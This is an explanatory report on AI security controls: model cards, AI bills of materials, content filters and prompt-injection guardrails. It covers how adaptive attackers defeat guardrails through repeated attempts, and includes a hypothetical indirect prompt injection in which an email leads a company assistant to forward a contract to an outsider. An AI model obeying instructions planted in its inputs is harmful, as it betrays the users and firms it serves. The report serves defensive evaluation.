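# Model cards, AI bills of materials, content filters and prompt injection guardrails as AI security controls

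## What are these controls, and what does each one promise?

Organisations use model cards, AI bills of materials, content filters and prompt injection guardrails to secure the AI systems they deploy. Most of these systems are built around a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to respond to text with text. A model card is a document in which the developer describes a model's purpose, training, test results and limits. Laboratories publish a longer version, called a system card, with their large models. An AI bill of materials (AI-BOM) is a machine-readable inventory of the models, datasets and software in a system. Content filters are separate checks that block or flag the model's input before the model reads it (input filters) or its output before anyone receives it (output filters). A prompt injection guardrail is any measure meant to stop the model from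 obeying instructions that someone other than its user or operator has planted in its input.

An auditor can confirm in one visit that all four controls are present, but they are meant to do quite different things. Only the content filters and prompt injection guardrails act during an attack.

### A company assistant

A firm's staff might use an assistant that reads their email and files and can send messages for them. This assistant is an agent because it can act through tools. The US standards institute NIST (2025) depicts the typical enterprise system similarly. A layer of code surrounds a language model, documents, databases and web pages feed into the system, and the model can trigger outside applications such as email.

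Suppose an employee asks the assistant to summarize this week's emails from one supplier. The assistant's code combines the firm's standing instructions (the system prompt), the employee's request and the supplier's emails into a single text. The model reads that text and produces either an answer or a tool call, which is structured text that names an action and gives its details, such as the address and body of a message to send. The code carries out the action and returns the result to the model for the next step.

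The model card may have helped the firm choose a model, months before this request. The AI-BOM is stored in a repository with the assistant's code and covers the model, the email connector and the software libraries. The input filter checks the employee's request before it reaches the model, and some firms also use it on the fetched emails. The output filter checks the answer before the employee reads it. The prompt injection guardrail can be applied at several points. The firm can add a warning to the system prompt, mark off the emails with delimiters, choose a model whose developer trained it to ignore embedded instructions, run a detector over every email, or examine each tool call before the code executes it.

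### Disclosure, inventory and detection

A posture control is one whose presence an auditor can check by inspection, whether or not it withstands attack. For example, the auditor can confirm that a document exists or that a filter is switched on. Every control in the example can pass such a check, but passing means something different for each because each promises something different.

A model card promises disclosure. The developer tells customers some things about the model so that they can avoid using it for work it wasn't built for. *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond* (Nathanson, Lee et al., 2025) found that model cards and system cards describe where a model comes from and what ethical questions it raises, but seldom give machine-verifiable evidence related to a threat model, which is an explicit account of who might attack and how. The card also covers only the model, not the system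 prompt or email connector that a customer adds to it.

An AI-BOM promises an inventory. It extends the software bill of materials (SBOM), which *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners, treats as a nested list of ingredients. When a flaw is reported in a library or model, a firm with a good inventory can find out whether it is exposed. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), made up of the members' national cybersecurity agencies, proposed a set of fields for AI systems. One holds a hash of the model file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Another can link to the model card, and a third can list the input and output filters and the prompt injection controls in place. The inventory can also include robustness scores, though the guidance names no particular test. The group wrote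 that such an inventory is not sufficient on its own and has to feed tools such as vulnerability scanners.

Nathanson and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory learned something similar when they drew up an extensive AI-BOM template and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models on the laboratory's internal platform. Many entries rested on statements by the publisher that nobody could verify, and completing the form did not amount to understanding the system's security. They concluded that a list of parts does not show how the parts combine to create a weakness.

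Filters and guardrails promise to detect bad text when it arrives, although "detect" is a slightly loose word for what guardrails do. A warning in the system prompt detects nothing by itself, but it still relies on a model to tell a planted instruction from ordinary text. A fixed rule in the code that handles tool calls doesn't rely on a model for this. Detection is a much harder promise to inspect because it concerns inputs that do not exist yet, some of which an attacker will write with the detector in mind. Checking a hash gives a definite answer, whereas a detector is right some fraction of the time. Cryptographers can often prove that a cipher is secure under stated assumptions, but NIST notes that the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no comparable proofs, and that developers mostly adopt protections because they appear to work in practice.

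The usual evidence that a detector works is its score on a static test set, which is a fixed list of known attacks. An auditor can ask for that score, which is listed below with the other items open to inspection.

| Control | Property promised | What an auditor can check | What stays unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Disclosure: the developer has stated the model's purpose, training, test results and limits | The card exists, covers the expected topics and matches the model version in use | Whether the statements are true and complete; how the model behaves inside this assistant |
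| AI-BOM | Inventory: the firm knows which models, datasets and software the assistant contains | The file follows a standard format and carries a valid signature; hashes match the files in use | Whether a listed part is safe; whether the list omits one; how the parts interact |
| Input and output filters | Detection: forbidden text does not reach the model or leave it | The filters are on, cover the intended traffic and stop a sample of known attacks | How many new attacks get through, above all those written against these filters |
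| Prompt injection guardrail | Detection: instructions planted in emails and files do not steer the assistant | The measure is in place and has a score on a static test set | Whether it holds against someone who studies it and keeps trying |

### The attacks

In a jailbreak, the attacker is a user, either an employee or someone with an employee's login, who words a request so that the model produces what its developer has forbidden. In a direct prompt injection, the user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, such as a rule in the firm's system prompt against revealing salary data. NIST classifies both as direct prompting attacks, and in practice they overlap.

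An indirect prompt injection comes from a third party who doesn't use the assistant. For example, someone sends the firm an email containing text addressed to the model, perhaps an instruction to forward a contract to an outside address. When an employee asks for a summary of the email, the model may follow the instruction and send the contract. The employee did nothing wrong and is likely to be the victim. NIST attributes this weakness to language models receiving data and instructions through the same channel, so anyone who can write the data can try to write instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command.

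Definitions of "prompt injection" vary. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for attacks that turn the system against its user's intent. OpenAI, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, also counts a user's attempts to override higher-priority instructions. The choice of definition affects the reported failure rates. In tests that OpenAI updated in August, its model GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks and 3.77% of indirect ones, and the second figure is the relevant one for a buyer concerned about hostile email.

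### What the attacker can see and know

Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. An attacker with full access to the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can compute exactly how each change to the input shifts the output. An attacker with access to scores can send inputs and see the confidence score behind the model's or filter's verdict, which shows whether a failed attempt came close. An attacker with access only to answers sees the final text or a refusal. NIST uses the older terms white-box and black-box for the two ends of this range and gray-box for the partial knowledge in between.

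All of these levels of access can apply to the company assistant. If it runs on an open-weight model, which anyone can download, outsiders have the weights. A commercial filter may return a score with each verdict. The stranger sending email may not see the assistant's answers and may learn only whether the contract turned up. NIST reports that some attacks developed on open-weight models also work on closed ones, so using a closed model does not limit attackers to what they can learn from that model.

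Security researchers treat knowledge of how a defence works as separate from access, and assume by default that the attacker has it. The convention goes back to the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs, who argued in 1883 that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains the system. The assumption also suits AI guardrails, because vendors publish descriptions of them, employees change jobs, and an attacker can often buy the same product and practise in private, without leaving failed attempts in the victim's logs. Nasr and colleagues also assume that the attacker has plenty of computing power. They argue that if a cluster of processors can break a defence in a day, the defence should not count as secure merely because the attack needs that much computing.

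An adaptive attacker uses this knowledge to tailor the attack to the particular defence. *AttriGuard* (2026), which proposes a guardrail for agents, simulates such an attacker. The simulated attacker receives a written description of the defence and a summary of visible behaviour, such as which tool calls the defence blocked. It has no access to the model's internals and gets 200 tries per test case.

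### Success rates and false alarms

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts, or of attack goals, that succeed, and the two figures can differ widely. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes an experiment that sends each of 50 plainly worded requests to Llama 2-7B-Chat, an older open model, 100 times and reduces the 100 answers to one verdict per request. If, hypothetically, every request drew exactly one harmful answer, the success rate would be 1% per attempt and 100% per goal. The rate also depends on how success is judged, and Nasr and colleagues warn that the automated graders in common use are themselves models that an attack can fool.

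The false positive rate is the share of harmless inputs that a filter wrongly flags. It needs to be very low, because harmless inputs are far more common than attacks. If the assistant reads 10,000 emails a day and ten carry an attack, a filter that catches nine of the ten and has a false positive rate of 1% raises about 109 alarms, of which 100 are false. Many filters produce a score, and the firm chooses the threshold above which to block. A lower threshold catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. Lowering it is a poor way to catch well-disguised attacks. Many of the injections that got past the detectors in Nasr and colleagues' tests looked like routine office instructions, and a detector strict enough to stop them would have flagged much more legitimate text.

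An attack success rate also applies only to the setting in which it was measured. VentureBeat reported from Anthropic's system card that Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic more recently measured no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. That is a strong result, though it is the developer's own. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of what a browser agent encounters, zero failures would be compatible with about 2% of all scenarios being vulnerable.

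### Repeated attempts

An email costs almost nothing to send, so the chance that one attempt works matters less than the chance that any of many does. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, it fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k.

At p = 1%, an attacker has about a 10% chance of at least one success in ten tries, 50% in 69 tries and 63% in a hundred. With a filter ten times as good (p = 0.1%), the attacker has to send ten times as many emails, a thousand instead of a hundred, for the same 63% chance. To hold the risk below 10% over a thousand attempts, the firm would need a per-attempt success rate of about one in 9,500.

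Real attempts are not quite independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports tests by the security firm Gray Swan in which attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 had success rates of 4.7% at one attempt, 33.6% at ten and 63% at a hundred. The formula's prediction of 38% at ten attempts is close to the measured rate, but its prediction of 99% at a hundred is far too high. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes a passage from Anthropic that gives rates for Opus 5 of 0.2% at one attempt and 2.0% within fifteen, where the formula predicts about 3%. The same passage gives a rate of 20.0% within fifteen attempts for GPT-5.6 Sol.

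Differences between targets would explain the shortfall. Suppose half of all attack goals succeed 2% of the time and the other half never. The average is still 1%, but a hundred tries reach only 43% of goals, because repetition doesn't help with the second half. When targets are unequal, the average result is always lower than the formula gives for the average p. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) describes this effect for jailbreaks. Averaged over many prompts, the negative logarithm of the success rate falls as a power of k, much more slowly than the exponential decline expected for any single prompt. The formula is therefore a reasonable upper estimate for an attacker who just repeats the same kind of attempt.

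The chance p that an attempt succeeds does not stay constant when the attacker learns. Each refusal reveals something about what the defence detects, which the attacker can use in the next attempt. If p starts at 1% and rises by one percentage point after every failure, the chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is 43% instead of 10%. Access to scores speeds up this learning, since the attacker can keep the near misses and discard the rest.

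*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested six kinds of planted tool calls on one very small open model, with 1.5 billion parameters and a warning in its prompt. The paper calculates from the measured rates that an attacker who picks a kind at random each time succeeds within ten attempts about 80% of the time. An attacker who already knows the best kind succeeds within three attempts 83% of the time, and within ten more than 99% of the time.

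Larger models resist single attempts better, but repeated attempts have also succeeded against them. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) tested three commercial models, with their default safety settings on, against an automated attacker that revised its approach after each response. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed all the secrets planted in their instructions within ten rounds, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but revealed them too. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences and got past most of them more than 90% of the time, although the attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero.

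## What does a model card establish about security?

A model card records what the developer said about its model on a particular date. Some cards now include useful evidence about attacks, but the format did not begin as a security control, and most cards contain very little that a security team can use.

### The original proposal

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018), which they presented at a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed that developers attach a one- or two-page record to every model they release. Until then, according to *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022), people compared models mainly by their scores on a whole test set. Such a score can hide very poor results for a small group. Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, had found that commercial face recognition systems failed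 to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on groups such as darker-skinned women. These errors were discovered only after companies had deployed the systems.

The proposed card has nine sections. Model Details gives the developer, version, date and licence. Intended Use describes the purposes and users the developer had in mind, and the uses that are out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues took the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys. Factors lists the groups of people, the instruments and the environments across which performance might vary. Metrics, Evaluation Data and Training Data cover how the developer measured performance and what data it used for testing and training, although the training data entry can be minimal if the data are proprietary. Quantitative Analyses breaks the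 results down by group and by combinations of groups, such as older men. The last two sections are Ethical Considerations and Caveats and Recommendations.

One of the two sample cards describes a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's "smiling" classifications were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. A buyer could use this result to decide where not to use the model, which is the kind of decision Mitchell and colleagues wanted cards to support.

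None of the nine sections covers who might attack the model. The proposal recommends testing on challenging cases, but its example is a workplace system tested on children and elderly people, who aren't trying to make the system fail. Mitchell and colleagues treated adversarial testing and third-party audits as separate tools to use alongside the card. They also wrote that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s) of the card itself", and doubted that standardization could prevent misleading cards in the near term.

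### From model cards to system cards

People use a large language model for far more tasks than its developer can list, whereas a smile detector has only one. *EvalCards* (2025), which proposes a separate format for test results, notes that the original template predates such general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety tests or risk assessments. Laboratories have responded by publishing much longer documents. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 212 pages, and its June card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review on the forum LessWrong, a regular reader of these cards admits to skipping parts of the June card.

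The name "system card" suggests that the document covers the safeguards around the model as well as the model itself, although developers use "system card" and "model card" loosely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model, but Fable 5.1 has additional safeguards that prevent it from performing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A description of the model alone would omit these safeguards.

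Security tests now have their own chapters in model cards. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5, for example, has a chapter on agent safety that includes a prompt injection benchmark and a section on adaptive attackers in settings such as coding.

A more recent example, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated July 24, describes tests that Anthropic ran before release, including tests of prompt injection. The 2.0% rate within 15 attempts mentioned earlier comes from a Gray Swan benchmark. On the same benchmark, Opus 4.8 had a rate of 5.5% and the best model from another developer, Meta's Muse Spark, had 16.5%, according to the passage that Schneier on Security quotes.

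The card also reports weaknesses. The security vendor NeuralTrust highlights Anthropic's finding that Opus 5 sometimes gives more operational detail than it should and is more susceptible to harmful requests presented as fiction or roleplay. The model's safety results were consistently better with the system prompt of claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, than on the bare API, which other firms use to build on the model. Anthropic therefore recommends that those firms add comparable safeguards. The difference in results is probably the most important finding for the company assistant described earlier, because a firm that builds its own assistant writes its own system prompt and doesn't automatically get the better results.

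Such evidence quickly goes out of date. Anthropic has released newer models since July, and one of them, Claude Fable 5.2, led an AI ranking in November, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* (2026).

### How complete are the cards?

Most models have nothing like a 300-page card. Researchers usually study the cards on Hugging Face, a major platform where anyone can upload a model and write its card. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites a survey of 159,000 models on the platform. Only 14% came with information about their training datasets, 18% with information about bias and 32% with a licence.

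*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined a much smaller sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, for models of different types and sizes, and graded how fully each card covered each topic. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements. About 60% covered out-of-scope uses, and only about 20% covered interpretability, or how people can understand the model's workings. Developers seem more willing to document what users need to run a model than what might discourage them from using it.

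Popular models tend to have better cards. *Learning From the Best* (2026) graded cards from 0 to 5 and found higher scores among the 1,000 most-downloaded models than among the 1,000 least-downloaded. A firm that chooses a well-known model can therefore expect a better card than the broad surveys suggest, though perhaps not on security. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) ran an automatic extraction tool on 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each and found that information about limitations and safety risks was often missing.

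These studies measure whether a card covers a topic, not whether its statements are true. There is much less evidence about accuracy, and some of it comes from developers' own corrections. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 records that Anthropic lowered one benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. The changelog in its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 records that several figures had carried the wrong model's name. These errors are minor, but a changelog can include only errors that someone has noticed. To find others, an outsider would usually have to rerun the tests, which requires the prompts, the settings and access to the model.

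Large developers rarely publish enough for that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models and business practices, in cards or elsewhere. The researchers asked companies to submit reports and gathered the information themselves for six that did not. Each company had a chance to respond to its score. The average was 40.69 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

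The companies disclosed many test results, but generally gave too little detail about their methods for others to reproduce the tests. Only some let outsiders test a model before release. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. This matters for security because a model trained on a published set of attacks might score well on them but still be vulnerable to new ones.

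A long model card can omit basic facts. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and architecture. By contrast, more than 90% of the cards in the small Hugging Face sample covered architecture.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall exaggerates the decline in openness. Wan and colleagues replaced some indicators and made others stricter for 2025. Only 30% of the companies they contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% the year before, and companies that prepare their own reports tend to score considerably higher. Some of the decline was real. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computing power it had used for training, but did not in 2025.

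### Why a good score may not carry over

Even a complete and honest card is weak evidence that a particular system will withstand attack. One reason is that the developer, which wants to sell the model, chooses the tests and writes up the results. Outside testers help, but readers depend on the developer to identify them. Anthropic published the Fable 5 card without mentioning that the research group CAIS had contributed to one of the evaluations, and added a note about it two days later.

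Another reason is that cards mostly report averages, whereas an attacker looks for the weakest point. Suppose a developer tests n attack scenarios with success rates p₁ to pₙ and reports the average,

(p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n.

An attacker who can choose the scenario will choose the one with the highest success rate. With n scenarios, that rate can be up to n times the average, capped at 100%. If a hypothetical card reports an average of 2% over 50 scenarios, attacks might succeed every time in one scenario and never in the other 49. The original proposal's breakdown by group partly solves this problem for fairness, because researchers can list many of the relevant groups in advance, but they can't list attacks that nobody has invented yet.

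A model card describes one version of a model in certain settings. Mitchell and colleagues illustrated this with a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Its first version performed poorly on several terms, including "gay" and "lesbian", while its fifth gave more equitable results. They concluded that every new version needs an updated card.

New versions can also be less secure. As the blogger cozypet points out, Anthropic reported in its Opus 4.8 card that the model was less robust than Opus 4.7 in several agent settings. On another Gray Swan benchmark, an attacker with a hundred attempts succeeded about 9.6% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 6.0% against Opus 4.7. A firm that upgraded its assistant automatically but still relied on the old card would have overestimated the assistant's security.

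The firm's own changes have similar effects. If it fine-tunes the model (trains it further on the firm's own data), the weights change and the published scores no longer describe the model in use. If it connects the assistant to email, the weights stay the same, but strangers can now send text to the model. Safeguards can change too. According to the changelog for the Fable 5 card, an earlier version of the card described the initial version of one set of safeguards.

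### A copied card

An ordinary model card is also text without a signature to show who wrote it. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a malicious imitation that the security firm found on Hugging Face on May 7. The imitation's name, Open-OSS/privacy-filter, was close to the genuine openai/privacy-filter. Its card copied OpenAI's almost word for word and linked to OpenAI's real model card.

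It differed in one place, where the impostor told users to download the repository and run a script. On Windows, the script installed malware that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run it on Windows to treat the computer as fully compromised.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's list of trending models, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considered these numbers almost certainly inflated, so they don't show how many people were victims. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that looked automatically generated and followed one of two patterns. HiddenLayer also found six repositories under a related account that contained a nearly identical malicious script. Several had names that included those of well-known models, such as DeepSeek and Qwen. Hugging Face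 has disabled access to the fake Privacy Filter, according to The Hacker News (2026).

A reviewer checking the fake card for completeness would have given it almost the same score as the original, and the fake model's popularity would have reassured them too. The reviewer could have caught the fraud by checking the name of the account that published the model, or by following a link from OpenAI's own website instead of searching the platform.

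### What cards are good for

Cards are still useful to a security team, especially for comparing models. On the benchmark in the Opus 5 card, GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of 20.0% was little better than the 20.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.5, so a buyer can see that the newer model was not much safer on this test. Anthropic published this comparison, and its own models did best, so the buyer should look for the same result elsewhere. Even so, because the benchmark is shared, OpenAI and others can dispute specific results.

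A standard format also makes missing tests easier to notice. If one developer reports tests of attacks on browser agents and another does not, a customer can ask the second for its results. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that would make these gaps easier to track by combining the developer's report with information about each benchmark and logs of individual test runs. The logs would include prompts, answers, scores and settings, so an outsider could check how the developer arrived at a score, but not whether it chose the right tests.

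Finally, a dated card creates a public record that others can hold the developer to. In its Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic made a commitment about "all future frontier models" more capable than Opus 4.5. When the Opus 4.6 card described this commitment as covering "all future models", Anthropic corrected the wording and noted the change. The corrected promise is narrower, and anyone can compare the two versions. The Opus 4.8 card is a better example, since Anthropic put an unflattering result in its executive summary. Some jurisdictions now require developers to publish certain information about their models, which makes false statements riskier.

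### How to read a card's security claims

In a single model card, for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported attack success rates ranging from zero to 78.6%, depending on the setting, the number of attempts and the safeguards. A security team should therefore check the conditions of a test before using its result.

| What to look for | Why it matters | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker's access and knowledge | A static test set is much easier to withstand than an adaptive attacker | The Anthropic card for Opus 4.5 has a section on adaptive attackers |
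| The number of attempts | A real attacker can usually try again | For Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without safeguards, VentureBeat gives 17.8% for one attempt and 78.6% by the 200th |
| Whether filters were on | The buyer may not have the same filters | In the same test, safeguards reduced the rate by the 200th attempt from 78.6% to 57.1% |
| The setting and version | Results for a chat product may not apply to a firm's own agent | NeuralTrust notes that Opus 5 did better with the claude.ai system prompt than on the bare API |
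| Who tested | A developer has an interest in good results | The Decoder attributes the general injection test of Opus 5 to Gray Swan |

The last row needs care because an outside firm can design a benchmark that the developer then runs. The team should find out who chose the attacks, who ran them and who judged whether they succeeded. Before comparing two models, it should also check that both faced the same benchmark and number of attempts. For example, Opus 4.8 has a rate of 5.5% on one Gray Swan benchmark with 15 attempts and 9.6% on another with 100, so a newer model with a rate of 7% could be better or worse than Opus 4.8, depending on the benchmark.

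If the card doesn't give these conditions, the team can ask the developer for them or treat the model as untested for its own purposes. For the company assistant, the most relevant test would have an adaptive attacker send many emails to the same model version, running with the firm's own system prompt, tools and filters. No developer can put that result in a card, because only the firm has the complete system, so the firm has to run the test itself or hire someone who can.

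## What does an AI bill of materials record, and how complete are real ones?

An AI-BOM extends the ordinary software bill of materials, which is most useful just after someone announces a flaw. In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a severe flaw in Log4j, a free library that Java programs use to keep logs. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (Zhang, Lyu and Habibi Gharakheili, 2026) reports that Log4j was a hidden dependency in more than 10 million software projects. Many of the affected firms had bought or built a program that contained Log4j, sometimes several layers down, without ever choosing it themselves.

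A firm with SBOMs can search them for the flawed library's name and version instead of searching every program it runs or asking every supplier. Suppose the company assistant's email connector includes a web toolkit that contains the library. If the SBOM records both links, the search finds the assistant. The supplier can then publish an advisory on whether the flaw is dangerous in its product, so the firm can avoid fixing things that don't need it.

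CISA also wants firms to be able to rule a program out because the flawed component isn't on its list. That requires a complete list, which is much more demanding than the one correct entry needed to find an affected program.

### What AI adds

An ordinary SBOM would cover the assistant's connector and libraries. But two assistants with identical code can behave quite differently if their weights differ, and the weights depend on the training data and often on an earlier model (the base model) that someone fine-tuned. The system prompt and external services, such as a hosted model or an email provider, also affect behaviour.

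The two dominant formats are SPDX, which dates from 2011 and grew out of the need to track software licences, and CycloneDX, which dates from 2018 and focused on vulnerabilities from the start. Zhang and colleagues report that CycloneDX added fields for models and data in June 2023. The standards body Ecma International adopted CycloneDX 1.7 in December 2025, and its *Standard ECMA-424* (2025) lists machine learning models and services among the things the format can describe.

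CycloneDX treats a model as a component, like a library, but with its own type. CycloneDX's *AI Models and Model Cards* gives the example of a text-to-speech model. The model's entry names its base model under "ancestors" and includes a model card with test results, limitations and ethical considerations. It also refers to a separate entry for the training dataset.

SPDX groups its fields into modules called profiles. Version 3.0, from April 2024, added an AI profile for models and a Dataset profile, to be used alongside the existing profiles for software and licences. Its designers left prompts and agents for version 3.1. SPDX (2026) announced the first release candidate for testing in January and warned that some features might change. *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) lists updated AI and Dataset profiles and a new profile for services.

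### An entry for the company assistant

Suppose the firm has fine-tuned an open-weight model on some of its own emails. A short AI-BOM for the assistant in CycloneDX might look like this:

```json
{
  "bomFormat": "CycloneDX",
  "specVersion": "1.7",
  "version": 1,
  "components": [
    {
      "bom-ref": "mail-model",
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "mail-assistant-model",
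      "version": "2.1",
      "hashes": [
        { "alg": "SHA-256", "content": "(64 hexadecimal digits)" }
      ],
      "pedigree": {
        "ancestors": [
          {
            "type": "machine-learning-model",
            "name": "open-base-model",
            "version": "3.0"
          }
        ]
      },
      "modelCard": {
        "modelParameters": {
          "task": "text-generation",
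          "datasets": [{ "ref": "mail-examples" }]
        }
      }
    },
    {
      "bom-ref": "mail-examples",
      "type": "data",
      "name": "anonymized-supplier-emails",
      "version": "2026-06"
    },
    { "type": "file", "name": "system-prompt.txt", "version": "14" },
    { "type": "library", "name": "email-connector", "version": "4.2.0" }
  ],
  "services": [{ "name": "hosted-mail-api" }]
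}
```

The hash lets the firm check that the weights on its server are the ones it listed. If someone reports a problem with the base model, a search for "open-base-model" will find this assistant even though its own model has a different name. The system prompt appears as an ordinary file. CISA allows an SBOM to omit files that aren't code or to include those that matter for security, such as configuration files.

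The entry would contain less if the firm rented a commercial model over the internet. The firm would never hold the weights, so it could not compute their hash, and CISA and the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group tell authors to mark the hash as unknown. The firm would have to rely on the provider's version name and trust that the model behind it had not changed. Online services also change very often. CISA wants a new SBOM for every software version, but acknowledges that for cloud services this could overwhelm the provider and the customer.

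### The G7 fields

In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published guidance that is not tied to either format. It proposes 50 optional fields in seven clusters, in addition to the usual SBOM fields.

| Cluster | Number of fields | What it describes | Fields that matter most for security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The AI-BOM itself | Author, author's signature, date of last update, stage at which the author generated it |
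| System | 9 | The AI system as a whole | Components, data flow between them, use of customers' data |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system | Hash and hash algorithm, identifier, producer, description (including base models) |
| Datasets | 10 | Data for training and testing | Origin, hash, sensitivity |
| Infrastructure | 2 | What the system runs on | Software dependencies, link to a hardware inventory |
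| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures | Controls in place, certifications, known vulnerabilities |
| Performance indicators | 2 | Measurements | Security metrics such as robustness |

The hash and the author's signature are the easiest fields to verify. The signature shows who signed the AI-BOM and that nobody has altered it since. It does not show that the contents are true, because an author who lists the wrong dataset can still produce a valid signature. CISA's SBOM guidance describes the signature in much the same way, and treats accuracy and completeness as separate matters outside its scope. It suggests analysing the compiled program to find components that the SBOM omits, but there is no comparably reliable way to work out a model's training data from its weights.

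The data flow field may be the most informative one for the company assistant. If filled in properly, it would record that strangers' emails reach the model and that the model's output can reach an email service, the two conditions for the contract theft described earlier. But the field can hold a plain description or just a link to a document, and a vulnerability scanner can do little with either.

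The field for security controls does not show how well they work. A firm could enter "input/output filters" whether its filter stops nearly every attack or hardly any. The working group considered a separate field for how much a system can decide on its own. It recognized that this autonomy mattered, particularly for agents, but left the field out because countries may treat autonomy differently. An assistant that only drafts messages could therefore have almost the same AI-BOM as one that sends them.

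### Nearly 98,000 generated AI-BOMs

In the Hugging Face study mentioned earlier, Erfan and colleagues measured how much of this information a tool can gather from public model pages. They ran a free generator from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, on 97,940 models. These were about 3% of a snapshot of 2,942,466 models, and most were for text generation.

The generator reads a model's card, metadata and configuration files, writes a CycloneDX file, and scores its completeness out of 100. Erfan and colleagues wanted to measure the gaps, so they did not fill any by hand. They checked that each file had a valid structure, and compared 100 of their score records with the generator's reports to make sure they had copied the scores correctly.

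The AI-BOMs had a mean score of 54.31. Half scored between 50.90 and 58.10, and the highest score was only 68.70. The 269 models with that score were mostly from well-known families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and many were copies that other people had compressed or republished.

The share of completed fields varied greatly between the score's five categories. Required fields were complete in every file, while model card fields, which include datasets, limitations and safety risks, were 19.51% complete on average. Of the AI-BOMs, 71,640 (73%) gave a licence and 38,542 (39%) named a dataset. Only 17% described technical limitations, and 10% had a safety risk assessment.

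### How the score works

The generator first scores each category i separately:

Sᵢ = (number of fields present / number of fields in the category) × Wᵢ,

where Wᵢ is the category's weight. It then adds the five scores and multiplies the sum by a penalty factor. Applying the formula to the mean of each category gives about 57 points before penalties:

| Category | Weight | Mean share of fields present | Points |
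|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.00 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40.00% | 8.00 |
| Basic component information | 20 | 81.75% | 16.35 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.85 |
| External references | 10 | 68.02% | 6.80 |
| Total | 100 | | 57.00 |

Two or three missing "critical" fields reduce the score by 10%, and four or more reduce it by 20%. Five or more missing "important" fields reduce it by another 5%. A 5% penalty on 57.0 gives 54.2, very close to the reported mean of 54.31, so nearly all the AI-BOMs probably received that penalty and no other.

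The lowest score in the sample was 46.60, so even the worst-documented models got nearly half the points. The mean was only about eight points higher. The formula gives the same lowest score to an AI-BOM with the lowest observed value in every category: 20 + 8 + 14.3 + 1.8 + 5 = 49.1 points, or 46.6 after the 5% penalty.

Every model gets 20 of these points even if nobody has documented anything about it, because the generator fills in all four required fields: the name and version of the format, a serial number and the version of the AI-BOM. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* defines these fields as properties of the file itself, and the name of the format is always "CycloneDX". Without the required fields, the mean before penalties is 37 out of 80, or 46%.

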